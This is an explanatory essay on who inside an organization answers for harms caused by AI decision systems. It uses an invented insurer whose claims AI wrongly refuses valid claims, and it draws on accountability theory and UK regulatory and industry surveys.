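# Where accountability for AI harms ends up inside organizations

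## What accountability means inside an organization

Accountability is a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It matters in practice to any organization that lets artificial intelligence (AI) decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance payment or a welfare benefit. When such a system harms someone, the law can often hold the organization responsible. Whether a particular person inside the organization must also answer for the harm depends on how the organization divides its work and who can ask that person to explain.

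### An invented insurer

In a hypothetical case, an insurer lets an AI system decide 100,000 claims a year. In 95% of them, the system reaches the same result as the insurer's staff would have. In the other 5,000, it refuses a valid claim, which is about 20 refusals every working day.

The insurer's chief operating officer runs its technology, including the claims system, and is therefore the technology owner. The head of claims runs the activity where the insurer uses the AI and is the business owner. The chief risk officer checks that the insurer does not take on more risk than its board has agreed to. An outside supplier built the system, and a clerk reviews the cases it flags. The affected people are the policyholders whose claims fail.

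### An actor, a forum and consequences

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping and once described what subjects owed their rulers. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, traces that history and offers a narrow modern definition that has particularly influenced research into algorithms. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or a whole organization, and the forum can be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a journalist or a boss. Bovens wanted to check critics' claim that the European Union lacked accountability, so he needed a test that an arrangement either passes or fails.

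Many practices that are called accountability fail this test. A company that publishes a report on its use of AI is being transparent, but no particular body has to examine the report. When a company consults customers before launching a system, the conduct in question has not happened yet, and the customers do not judge it. Orders and bonus schemes control what people do without requiring them to justify anything.

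Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from giving a voluntary briefing. The sanction can be informal, and it can come from outside the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot issue orders may still report to a parliament that can.

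Suppose the insurer's head of claims presents the refusal figures to a board committee every quarter. If the committee can ask why valid claims are being refused, and can cut a bonus or withdraw the system when the answer is poor, the head of claims is accountable to it. If the committee just notes the figures and moves on, the head of claims has only supplied information. The same manager usually has both roles, answering to superiors as an actor and holding subordinates to account as a forum.

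The committee may well include nobody who represents the refused policyholders. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action, or their representatives, almost always deserve a place in the forum. Bovens's definition does not require this, so under it an executive can be fully accountable to a board without owing an explanation to anyone the system has harmed.

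The AI system cannot take the actor's role. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) compares it with a human operator, who knows that a bad decision may damage their own future. Engineers can retrain a model, restrict it or shut it down, but it has no career or professional standing to lose. The people and institutions around it bear the consequences of its actions.

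### Responsibility, liability and blame

Everyday English treats several words as near-synonyms of accountability, and Bovens points out that languages such as French, German and Japanese do not separate "accountability" from "responsibility". The differences matter because a firm can have one without the others.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A task or area assigned to a person, whether or not anyone later makes them answer for it | The head of claims has the job of settling claims correctly |
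| Accountability | A relationship in which someone must explain conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences | The head of claims must justify the refusals to a committee that can act on the answer |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay or be punished, which usually falls on the firm before any person in it | The insurer owes the refused policyholders their money |
| Blame | A judgment that someone caused a harm and was at fault in doing so | Someone launched the system without testing it on past claims |

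Cooper and colleagues take this account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. They distinguish an accountable party, who must answer for a harm, from a liable party, who must compensate the victims. A party can be accountable or liable without being to blame. Because of their position, the head of claims may have to explain a failure that the supplier caused. Under strict liability, which applies to certain kinds of harm, victims receive compensation without having to prove fault. Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability for harms with many contributors, because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from the victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

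That is a strong argument for making firms pay, but it leaves open who inside the firm must explain what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must compensate misses much else of value, including answerability.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the main obstacle to accountability the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The problem applies as readily to companies.

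Suppose a regulator asks who caused the insurer's 5,000 wrongful refusals. The supplier trained the system on old claims records. The chief operating officer bought it and connected it to the insurer's files. The head of claims agreed to use it for routine decisions, the chief risk officer accepted 95% as good enough, and the clerk checked only what the system flagged. Nobody decided to refuse 5,000 valid claims, and each step that led to the refusals looks defensible.

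Machine learning, the method of building software by training it on data, lengthens the list. Cooper and colleagues describe how different groups define the problem, gather the data, choose a type of model, train many versions, pick the best by a measure such as average accuracy, and monitor it in use. A supplier may also start from a model that another company trained, which many people helped build. Time adds to the difficulty. Bovens observes that an organization's conduct reflects "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" because the people who shape a practice often leave before anyone can see that it works badly.

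Bovens describes four ways for such a forum to pick an actor. It can treat the organization itself as the actor. It can call the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which suits only small collegial bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, as medical tribunals do with doctors and, in a modified form, UK regulators do with bank executives under the Senior Managers Regime. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. Thompson likewise argued in a 1980 article that blaming the top or blaming everyone distorts the idea of responsibility.

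### Why a firm can pay while nobody inside it answers

Courts and regulators still often pursue the organization, because they then don't have to work out who did what. If the refused policyholders sue, the court has to establish that their claims were valid and that the insurer did not pay, but not whether the fault lay in buying, launching or monitoring the system. The insurer pays what it owes, and everyone involved keeps the same job without having explained their part in the refusals.

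In April 2010, a deep-water drilling rig working for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Thompson (2017) recounts in *Designing Responsibility* that the US government made BP manage the clean-up and compensate victims while investigations and lawsuits had still not entirely settled which companies and individuals were responsible. A national commission found that when the rig exploded, workers on it did not know who was in charge.

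Thompson objects that holding only the organization responsible is unfair, because it either blames all members equally or excuses them all, whatever each one did. Individuals still bear the cost of the penalty. If the insurer recovers its losses by shrinking the bonus pool, the clerk loses money along with the executive who approved the launch.

A payment from the company's general funds also does less to prevent the next harm. Incentives work on people who can see a link between their own decisions and what happens to them, and such a payment doesn't create that link. DeBardeleben makes the related point that liability arrives mainly after the damage unless a firm turns its legal exposure into checks that operate before the AI acts.

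Without individual accountability, organizations are also harder to fix, because nobody can redesign a job without knowing what its holder decided. Thompson's example is the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. Its report contained sentences such as "Information was not shared", which do not show who should have shared it or which office needed to change. One of the commission's two chairs said later that a list of culprits would have broken the commission apart and destroyed its credibility. Thompson replies that reformers need to know who made which decisions, even if they do not publish names or punish anyone, because otherwise they cannot tell a bad decision from a badly designed job.

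Thompson offers these cases as illustrative sketches, so they support the reasoning but don't measure how much individual accountability reduces later failures. More accountability is not always better. Bovens, who treats learning as one of accountability's main purposes, warns that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies" and make them less effective.

### Sorting out individual shares

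Thompson thinks a forum can go further in holding individuals responsible than people usually assume, even when many are involved. The 2017 chapter applies two tests of moral responsibility, which together come close to blame in the sense of cause plus fault. The causal test is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act or omission. The volitional test is whether the person could have done otherwise, or whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

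Large organizations give people excuses against both. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If we accept this from one person, everyone else involved can say the same, and no one can be held responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary to produce the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

Ignorance excuses an executive only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee a particular refusal does not excuse the chief operating officer if a competent person in that post should have expected errors of that kind. People who claim they were compelled usually had other choices, though unpleasant ones. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, investment banks relentlessly pressed credit rating agencies for high ratings on the securities they sold, and rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's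 revenue in the year before the collapse. The agencies could still have lowered their ratings sooner.

Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. One person may well have skipped the test on past claims, even though no single person caused all 5,000 refusals.

Even so, Thompson concedes that the individual faults together often don't account for all of the harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further, arguing that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such conclusions are drawn too quickly and result mainly from the method their proponents use.

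Thompson's own way around the shortfall is to appoint specific people in advance to oversee how the organization works and to answer for any failure to correct its defects. This adds more people, though with more precisely defined duties. At the insurer, the natural candidate is the chief risk officer, who would face a difficulty Thompson describes. An overseer needs inside knowledge but must stay independent of the colleagues who supply it.

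### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, argued in 1996 that computers weaken accountability further, and described four barriers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later restated these barriers for machine learning. The problem of "many hands" makes it hard to tell who caused a harm, because teams build software out of parts that other teams and companies wrote. "Bugs" make it hard to assign fault, because people come to see software errors as a natural hazard that no one could have prevented. The computer becomes a scapegoat when people blame the machine and overlook those who chose to rely on it. Under "ownership without liability", a company keeps the rights to its software but disclaims liability for damage in its contracts.

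The insurer's 95% figure shows how easily an organization can switch between blaming bugs and scapegoating the system. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can dismiss any single missed tumor as an inevitable error, and can defend the overall results by saying that the system performs as they promised. Both answers treat the error rate as a given, although people decided what to measure and what level to accept. The insurer's figure also hides the fact that all 5,000 errors leave a policyholder unpaid and save the insurer money, at least until somebody complains.

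A system that absorbs complaints in this way is one form of accountability sink, an arrangement that leaves no person to answer them. Blame can also fall on the person working most closely with the machine. Cooper and colleagues note that manufacturers sometimes accuse users of misusing a system when the manufacturers never made its proper use clear. A person in the clerk's position then becomes a moral crumple zone, an operator who is blamed for a system they barely controlled.

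Researchers disagree about whether these barriers can be removed. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through many hands as a solvable technical challenge, and they look to better standards, audits at each stage of development and lasting institutions that can hold people to account. Drawing on 15 published papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reply in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try, for example when the only actor in view is an AI system that no one can sue or punish. But they accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible again. An insurer with executives, a board and a regulator has many people who could answer for a harm.

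One condition on Nguyen and colleagues' list, nominal responsibility, is more relevant to such a firm. It means that a person is responsible on paper but has no real authority over the system. It rests on only six coded passages, three from the papers and three from the interviews, compared with 48 for the dilution of accountability among an organization's roles and teams, though they caution that the counts do not measure how common a condition is. It could arise, for example, if the insurer named the chief operating officer as owner of the claims system but left every decision about which claims to pay with the head of claims.

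## Who is named as the owner of AI

A firm that adopts an AI system has to buy, pay for, list and approve it. At each step someone records a name, often that of the technology owner, such as the chief operating officer of the invented insurer. The law may leave this choice to the firm. For example, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the UK's Senior Managers Regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI.

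### Four steps that produce an owner

An insurer's head of claims may be the one who wants a claims system, but the technology staff have to check its security, connect it to the policy files and plan for outages. They therefore lead the talks with the supplier, and the chief operating officer signs the contract. Firms raised similar concerns in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on using outside suppliers' AI. Those suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material.

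Budgets show the same pattern. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026), a survey of 2,000 technology executives, reports AI spending as a share of the IT budget, at 14.5% in 2025 and a projected 24.9% in 2027. If the insurer pays for the claims system from its IT budget, the chief operating officer has to justify the fees every year. The money saved on refused claims appears in the claims department's budget, and neither budget accounts for the policyholders who were wrongly refused.

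Many firms also keep an inventory of the AI they use. IBM's institute advises them to record what they have deployed, who owns it, what it can access and how they monitor its performance. It assigns the registry of models to platform teams, the technology staff who run shared systems. The simplest choice for those staff is to list the person who runs the software as its owner, and none of the four items identifies the people the system affects. Some inventories do not get as far as naming an owner. In PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI*, Jennifer Kosar, who leads AI assurance at the consulting firm's US arm, lists unclear ownership among the problems companies have in tracking their AI.

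Risk sign-off often follows the three lines of defense model. The first line runs an activity and manages its risks, the second reviews the first, and the third audits both. For insurance claims, the first line would traditionally be the claims department, but PwC (2025) describes the first line for AI as the IT, engineering, data and AI teams that build and operate it. Under that description, the chief risk officer would send questions about the claims system to the chief operating officer's staff.

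Many of those questions are technical too. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous survey in the series, 88% of firms using AI monitored their models with measures such as accuracy, 74% tracked operational efficiency, and 72% tracked robustness and stability. Technology staff can answer questions about these measures without knowing why the system refused a particular claim.

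This account of how the technology function comes to own AI is inferred from what firms buy, count and measure, because none of these surveys followed a single system from purchase to approval. Ownership by the technology function suits a large share of AI. Operations and IT accounted for 22% of the uses that UK financial firms reported in 2024 and about 31% of systems in 2026, although the regulators warn that differences between the surveys limit comparison. When a firm uses AI to monitor its own network, the technology owner is also the business owner. But in 2024, the uses that firms rated highly material were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. If the technology function owns those systems too, a claims system can end up under someone who does not settle claims.

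Other AI systems never go through these steps. More than two-thirds of the technology executives in IBM's survey said business units bypass IT to adopt AI, and 70% said teams deploy technology faster than IT can track it. If the head of claims bought a tool this way, the insurer might have no recorded owner for it until something went wrong.

### Who else could own the system

The head of claims is the obvious alternative, because that manager is already responsible for claims decisions. IBM's institute recommends a split of this kind, in which platform teams run shared controls such as logging, while risk and compliance staff set limits and business teams own the results of each use and handle exceptions.

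McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in core business processes. Some said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance and thought another department should handle it. They saw compliance, especially its paperwork, as an administrative task that distracted staff from their main goals. Ten of the 15 spoke of a need for clearer lines of responsibility. Non-technical interviewees, such as those in marketing operations and business development, tended to see accountability as a matter for suppliers or the compliance department.

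The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, and nine of the 15 worked in IT, cybersecurity or data analytics, so the interviews can't show how common this reluctance is. The reluctance also isn't quite the same as refusing to take responsibility for results, since a head of claims might accept blame for bad claims decisions and still resist keeping records on the software that made them.

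The chief risk officer has authority across departments and often knows the regulations best. But a risk officer who owned the claims system would have to review their own work, and the insurer would lose the independent check the second line is meant to provide.

Companies often begin by giving AI governance to existing employees, and later hire senior managers and executives for it, according to the *AI governance profession report 2025* (2025). Some create a chief AI officer. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples: the bank HSBC, which announced David Rice as its first chief AI officer in March 2026, and the UK arm of the consulting firm Deloitte, which appointed its first in June.

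The size of the trend is hard to judge. BSI counted more than 20,000 top executives on LinkedIn with AI in their job titles, but a title doesn't show what its holder is accountable for. BSI also states that announcements of chief AI officers at large US companies and fast-growing technology firms have doubled every year. Its footnote cites a paper dated March 2023, which would be too early to show much of the growth BSI describes since 2023.

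Companies usually appoint a chief AI officer to promote AI. BSI lists the typical tasks as driving AI strategy, speeding up adoption, directing implementation and managing AI budgets. An officer whose success depends on adoption has little reason to look for wrongly refused claims. PwC Japan's *CAIO実態調査 2025* (2025), a survey of managers at companies with annual sales of at least 50 billion yen, describes a broader role in which the officer is expected to both create business value and manage risk. PwC Japan adds that actual duties vary by company. The drugmaker Moderna instead put AI under an executive who runs both human resources and IT.

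A committee can bring together the chief operating officer, the head of claims and the chief risk officer. BSI cites a 2026 survey by the technology publisher Foundry in which 83% of organizations had or intended to set up an AI steering committee or task force. PwC considers committees essential early on, when a firm has to agree on which risks to accept, but warns that they become a bottleneck if they have to review every system.

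That leaves the chief executive, who can overrule both the chief operating officer and the head of claims. In a 2025 BSI survey, 31% of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. In IBM's survey, 80% of technology executives reported orders from the chief executive to transform the business with AI. Chief executives therefore seem readier to push for AI than to take responsibility for it, though the two samples differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

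BSI finds little evidence that any of these ownership models consistently works better or prevents failures better than the others. In its view, firms tend to assign AI to whoever already has authority. AI stays with the chief information officer where that executive is powerful, and moves to a chief data and AI officer where data teams have influence. On this account, the choice of owner reflects the firm's internal politics from before AI arrived, and the people affected by the system have no part in it.

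### What the surveys asked and found

PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026) asked Irish business leaders the same question about who leads AI governance that PwC asked in its US survey, so these two surveys are the easiest to compare. The other surveys asked different people different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | Controls for AI, and who is accountable for AI uses and their outputs; several answers allowed | 84% of firms using AI had an accountable person or persons for their AI framework. Of firms using or planning AI, 72% named executive leadership, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% business users |
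| PwC, September–October 2025 | 310 US business leaders, directors or above | The function with primary responsibility for driving responsible AI and AI governance; one answer | 56% named IT, engineering, data and AI teams |
| PwC Ireland, May 2026 | Irish business leaders, number not given | The same question as in the US | 28% data or AI teams, 28% shared, 21% IT or engineering, 12% legal or compliance, 0% business units |
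| IBM Institute for Business Value, January–April 2026 | 2,000 technology executives in 33 geographies | Accountability for outcomes in systems they do not fully control | Two-thirds said they had it |
| BSI, 2025 data | More than 850 business leaders in eight countries | Primary responsibility for AI strategy, investment and risk | 31% of chief executives said it was theirs |

The surveys appear to conflict most over business departments, which 57% of UK financial firms named and no Irish respondent did. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. UK firms could give several answers, and most named three or more accountable people or bodies, while Irish respondents had to choose one. The UK question was also about accountability for what AI produces, while the Irish one was about running the governance program. A bank could truthfully name its lending department in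 the UK survey and its data team in the Irish one.

The Irish zero may also come from a very small sample. PwC Ireland gives no sample size, but nearly every percentage it reports fits a sample of 43. A sample that small could easily miss an arrangement used by a few percent of Irish organizations.

The 72% figure for executive leadership doesn't show whether technology or business executives own AI. At the insurer, that category would include the chief operating officer, the head of claims and the chief risk officer.

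Survey results also differ on how clear ownership is. Among UK financial firms using AI, 84% had someone accountable for their AI framework. In PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI practices are still in their infancy in Ireland* (2026), 37% of Irish respondents named unclear ownership as one of their main barriers to putting responsible AI into practice, compared with 20% in the US. Only 28% of Irish respondents rated their organizations "very effective" on clear roles and accountability, compared with 52% in the US.

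Financial firms face closer supervision than most, which may explain some of the difference, but the problem remains. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, and *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) lists unclear accountability among the findings. A firm can name someone responsible for its AI framework and still be unsure who owns a particular system.

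PwC presents leadership by technology staff as progress because it puts responsibility close to the people who build the systems. It describes a shift away from shared committees, though a single survey can't measure change over time. Most of the technology executives IBM surveyed, by contrast, reported a burden, which IBM (2026) described as being "held accountable for AI systems they do not fully control".

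Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since PwC advises on AI governance and IBM sells AI and consulting. IBM also surveyed only technology executives, who may have reason to feel that they carry more than their share of responsibility. Heads of lending or claims might also have said that they answer for systems they do not control. IBM's sample leans toward large organizations, with average annual revenue of $14.4 billion. How technology owners feel about their responsibility is also separate from what they can see and change.

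### What the owner answers for

The 84% figure refers to firms that ticked, on a list of 16 governance measures, that they had a person or persons responsible for their AI *framework*. An executive can write the rules for AI without answering for any system that operates under them. The figure also doesn't show who can question the responsible person or impose consequences.

At the insurer, the chief operating officer might own the claims system in the sense of controlling its budget, keeping it running and making sure it complies with the AI policy. The officer could answer a committee's questions about any of these satisfactorily while the system went on refusing valid claims. The officer would be responsible for those refusals in name only.

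Even an accountable executive may not know enough about the firm's AI to explain much. In the 2024 UK survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, mainly because outside suppliers had built many of the models. Two years later, 94% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. Without monitoring, a named owner may learn of wrongful refusals only when policyholders complain.

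IBM's count of AI failures shows how narrowly an owner can view them. The organizations it surveyed averaged 54 incidents in the past year in which an AI agent, a system that can carry out several steps with little human help, did something unintended or harmful that people had to correct. IBM's institute grouped the incidents by their main impact on the business: data exposure or security breaches (37%), cascading system failures (33%), compliance issues (17%) and loss of stakeholder trust (13%). Harm to customers has no category of its own, so a wrongly refused claim would have to go under compliance or trust, if anyone recorded it at all.

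## Why a technology owner may not answer for the people affected

Suppose the insurer names its chief operating officer as the owner of the claims system. To answer in practice for people whose claims the system wrongly refuses, the officer must be able to see the harm and change what causes it, and must face consequences for it. Most executives already face consequences for outages and overspending, but the officer must also face them for the wrongful refusals.

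One person needs to meet all three conditions because each is weak alone. An executive who cannot see the refusals has no reason to act on them. One who sees them but cannot change the system can only report them to someone else, and one who loses nothing when refusals rise will probably attend to something else first. This is a practical test, and the law may still penalize an executive who could not meet it.

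### What the technology owner sees

The insurer's figures follow an Addleshaw Goddard example in which an AI tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. If the claims system is also available 99.9% of the time, every measure on the chief operating officer's dashboard looks good.

The system's accuracy would still be 95% if it had wrongly paid claims instead of wrongly refusing them. If the average claim is worth £2,000, paying 5,000 invalid claims would have cost the insurer £10 million, and the head of claims would have called the technology staff within weeks. The system instead refused 5,000 valid claims, so policyholders lost the £10 million and no department's budget suffered.

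An agreement rate also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated among refusals. UK home insurers accepted 73% of claims between 2022 and 2024, according to the FCA's *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025). At that rate, the insurer's staff would have paid 73,000 of its 100,000 claims and refused 27,000. The system refuses 32,000, of which 5,000 are valid. It agrees with staff 95% of the time, but roughly one in six of its refusals is wrong. A clerk who rechecked 200 randomly chosen refusals could expect to find about 31 mistakes, but nothing on the dashboard would prompt anyone to order that check.

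Complaints reveal little of this. If 500 of the 5,000 complain and the insurer pays them all, it spends £1 million and keeps £9 million. In the claims department's results, that £9 million looks the same as savings from catching invalid claims.

Five hundred complaints would not stand out either, since they come from 0.5% of the people who claimed. *Home and travel claims*, an analysis of FCA data by the UK consumer group Which?, found that the two worst home and travel insurers for complaints in 2025 received them from 25–30% of customers who claimed.

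The figure of 500 is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If three in ten of the wrongly refused policyholders complained, the insurer would still keep £7 million. It would break even only if all 5,000 complained and won, leaving aside handling costs, fines and lost customers.

Even the refusal rate depends on what the insurer counts as a claim. The FCA counts a claim from the customer's first contact about a possible loss, but some firms leave out contacts they regard as queries. The 2025 data showed Lloyds Bank General Insurance accepting 45–50% of buildings-only claims. The company told Which? that the true figure was around four in five, excluding inquiries that never became formal claims. Whoever chooses the definition for the insurer's dashboard can therefore make the same decisions look harsh or generous.

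Boards and claims executives don't necessarily see more than the technology owner. The FCA reviewed 15 home insurers and eight travel insurers and found that some boards received reports that focused mainly on financial performance and missed important problems for customers. Some firms had set their red, amber and green warning levels too low, which gave false reassurance. Twelve of the 23 had weaknesses in how they set these limits, and some had copied industry benchmarks.

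An earlier FCA review, of 20 larger insurance firms, found reports that counted overdue product reviews but included little about what the product reviews had found. Neither FCA review was about AI, but both suggest that an insurer adding an AI system may have no existing measure of wrongful refusals.

### Six decisions and who holds them

Six decisions largely determine how many valid claims the insurer refuses and for how long. The table assumes that the insurer made the chief operating officer the owner of the system and left everyone else's job unchanged.

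| Decision | Who can see the harm | Who can change the decision | Who faces consequences, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: what the system should aim for, such as copying past decisions | Head of claims, if someone rechecks refusals | Head of claims, through the supplier | Head of claims, for the cost of claims |
| Refusal threshold: how doubtful a claim must look before the system refuses it | Appeals staff, one case at a time | Head of claims, with technology staff entering the setting | Head of claims, for the cost of claims |
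| Data: the past claims and outside records the system uses | Nobody, until someone rechecks refusals | Supplier and technology staff | Chief operating officer, for the supplier's performance under the contract |
| Launch: when the system starts deciding real claims | Nobody, unless someone first tests it on past claims | Chief operating officer, with the chief risk officer able to object | Chief operating officer, for delay and cost |
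| Staffing of appeals: how many people review disputed refusals | Appeals staff, through the backlog | Head of claims | Head of claims, for staff costs |
| Shutdown: when to stop the system | Head of claims, through complaints | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer, for the delays that follow |

The chief operating officer controls the launch and the shutdown but never sees the harm directly. The head of claims comes closer to meeting the conditions, seeing some of the harm and controlling the objective, the threshold and appeals. But this role's incentives work against claimants, because a stricter threshold or a smaller appeals team improves the department's results. Nobody in the table loses anything when the system refuses a valid claim.

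One insurer in the FCA's 2025 review changed its threshold for storm claims after looking at the claims it had rejected. The insurers in the review received 118,890 storm claims during 2024, paid 32% and rejected 49%, while customers abandoned the other 19%. Some claims were rejected because the weather had not met the insurer's definition of a storm. The insurer that changed its threshold considered that its weather data might be inaccurate, so it lowered the wind speed it required. A technology owner watching the same process would have seen a working weather feed. The FCA did find that most of the rejected or abandoned claims had failed for valid reasons under the policy terms, so a high rejection rate alone doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong.

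Choosing a system's objective is also a judgment about how to treat claims. Another insurer in the review told its staff to look for ways to pay a claim before rejecting it, and gave examples of when they could go beyond the strict policy terms. A system trained to copy past decisions reproduces the attitude of the staff who made them. The head of claims could ask the supplier for a more generous system, but technology staff would have little reason to.

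Bad data inside a model is hard to find. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), a UK parliamentary hearing on AI in finance, the committee's chair asked whether the FCA would notice one rogue piece of data in a firm's model. David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, said he did not think so, and that the regulator would look for unexpected results and expect the firm to trace the cause. This approach works only if somebody at the firm is examining the results for customers.

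The chief operating officer seems most exposed at launch, but even then the consequences are uncertain. In Addleshaw Goddard's example, a senior manager approves a tool after a successful pilot, knowing it may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and puts imperfect safeguards in place. The law firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not "personally culpable" for the 5% of cases that go badly, though it calls the matter arguable. It also asks who answers when the manager who approved a tool has no responsibility for how it performs afterward. At the insurer, the chief operating officer could cite the pilot, and the head of claims could say that someone else approved the launch.

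Staffing decisions can hide the harm further. One firm in the FCA's 2025 review upheld 70% of complaints about its claims service, and its own reports showed it missing key service targets throughout 2024. It still cut its seasonal claims staff and left several posts empty. If the insurer did the same with its appeals team, fewer wrongly refused policyholders would get their money, and the department would save on both salaries and claims.

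The chief operating officer can shut the system down but has a reason not to. With claims arriving at a steady rate, the insurer has about 550 in progress when a decision takes two days and about 8,200 when it takes a month. Switching off the system would push the number back toward 8,200, or higher if the insurer had cut its claims staff in the meantime. The chief operating officer would have to justify that delay to the board by citing a harm that appears only in another department's complaints.

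### Whether managers should answer only for what they control

Management accountants have long debated a similar problem. Under the controllability principle, a firm should judge managers only on results they can control. According to the foreword to a doctoral thesis by Franz Fischer, early writers took the principle for granted. Later writers defended it on psychological grounds, arguing that managers lose motivation and make less effort when they are judged on things they can't control. On this view, the chief operating officer should not lose a bonus over wrongful refusals, because the head of claims sets the threshold.

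Firms often ignore the principle that accountability should match control. Simons (2010), in *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation*, drew on 102 field studies and found that the two matched closely in only a small number of tasks and functions. In most situations, managers answered for more than they controlled. Simons calls the difference the "Entrepreneurial Gap" and suggests that it comes from top management's desire for innovation. Firms use it to change strategy, satisfy customers or get people working across departments.

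The German multinational Henkel created such a gap on purpose. Its senior managers wanted to stimulate individual initiative, according to *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (Simons and Dávila, 2021), which followed the company from 2008 to 2013.

Goizueta Business School's *Managers' performance measures and their work behavior* summarizes a survey of 432 business managers by Fischer and three other researchers. Managers judged on less controllable measures reported more stress, but they also interpreted their roles more flexibly and worked with colleagues on problems they could not solve alone. The insurer needs this flexibility and cooperation from a chief operating officer who has no authority over the threshold.

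These findings support technology ownership less strongly than they first appear to. Simons describes what firms do, and his explanation is a hypothesis. The survey relies on managers' accounts of their own behavior and doesn't measure whether customers were better off.

The gap can also produce office politics. Elided Branches (2015), a blog post on Simons's paper, argues that holding managers accountable for more than they directly control works only when people across the organization share the same priorities. Otherwise, the people best at office politics usually win. If the insurer judged its chief operating officer on wrongful refusals and its head of claims on the cost of claims, it would give them conflicting incentives, and the head of claims would still control the threshold.

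If both were judged on the same number, such as the mistakes found in a monthly recheck of refusals, the chief operating officer would have a reason to raise the problem and the head of claims would have a reason to listen. The research therefore suggests that an owner doesn't always need direct control over the cause of a harm, because influence over a colleague can sometimes replace it. The other conditions still apply. The managers in the survey worked harder on problems that affected how their firms judged them, and wrongful refusals won't affect that judgment until someone counts them and attaches a consequence to the count.

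### A business owner who cannot assess the model

The insurer could instead make the head of claims the owner. The person named as accountable would then control the objective, the threshold and the staffing of appeals, but might be unable to assess the model.

In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, 34% of firms using or planning to use AI said they had a "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 46% reported partial understanding. People often quote the figure loosely. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, told the Treasury Committee that only 34% of management felt they had a full grasp of their models, then said later in the same session that 34% of institutions lacked a full understanding, which reverses the result. The survey question was about each firm's understanding, so the answers don't show how many managers, let alone heads of claims, understand the systems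 in their own departments.

The 34% probably also measures confidence more than knowledge. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told the same hearing that nobody fully understands what goes on inside these models. In his view, how well a firm needs to understand a model depends on what is at stake, and for a material risk its understanding has to be almost complete. He also described ways to limit what a firm has to take on trust, such as testing a model for unexpected behaviour, comparing it with a simplified version and adding a kill switch. By Hall's standard, few heads of claims would understand a system that refuses people thousands of pounds well enough to own it.

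Geale set a standard that a business owner could more easily meet. He told the committee that "I did not understand it" is no defense, because managers should understand what they are deploying or what they want it to achieve, and should be able to measure the result. He said the FCA had already taken enforcement action in the high-cost, short-term credit market, where a firm did not adequately understand its algorithm and produced poor outcomes. The head of claims doesn't need to read code to meet this standard, because rechecking 200 refusals takes knowledge of the policy terms, which claims staff have.

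The recheck would show that something was wrong, but not why. The 31 mistakes might come from the threshold, from a file that stopped loading, or from a new version of the supplier's model. Mutton said that knowing when a model has changed is one of the hardest parts of managing it. To find the cause, the head of claims would need help from the technology staff, and probably the supplier. So a business owner who cannot assess the model can still detect the harm, but depends on others to fix the cause.

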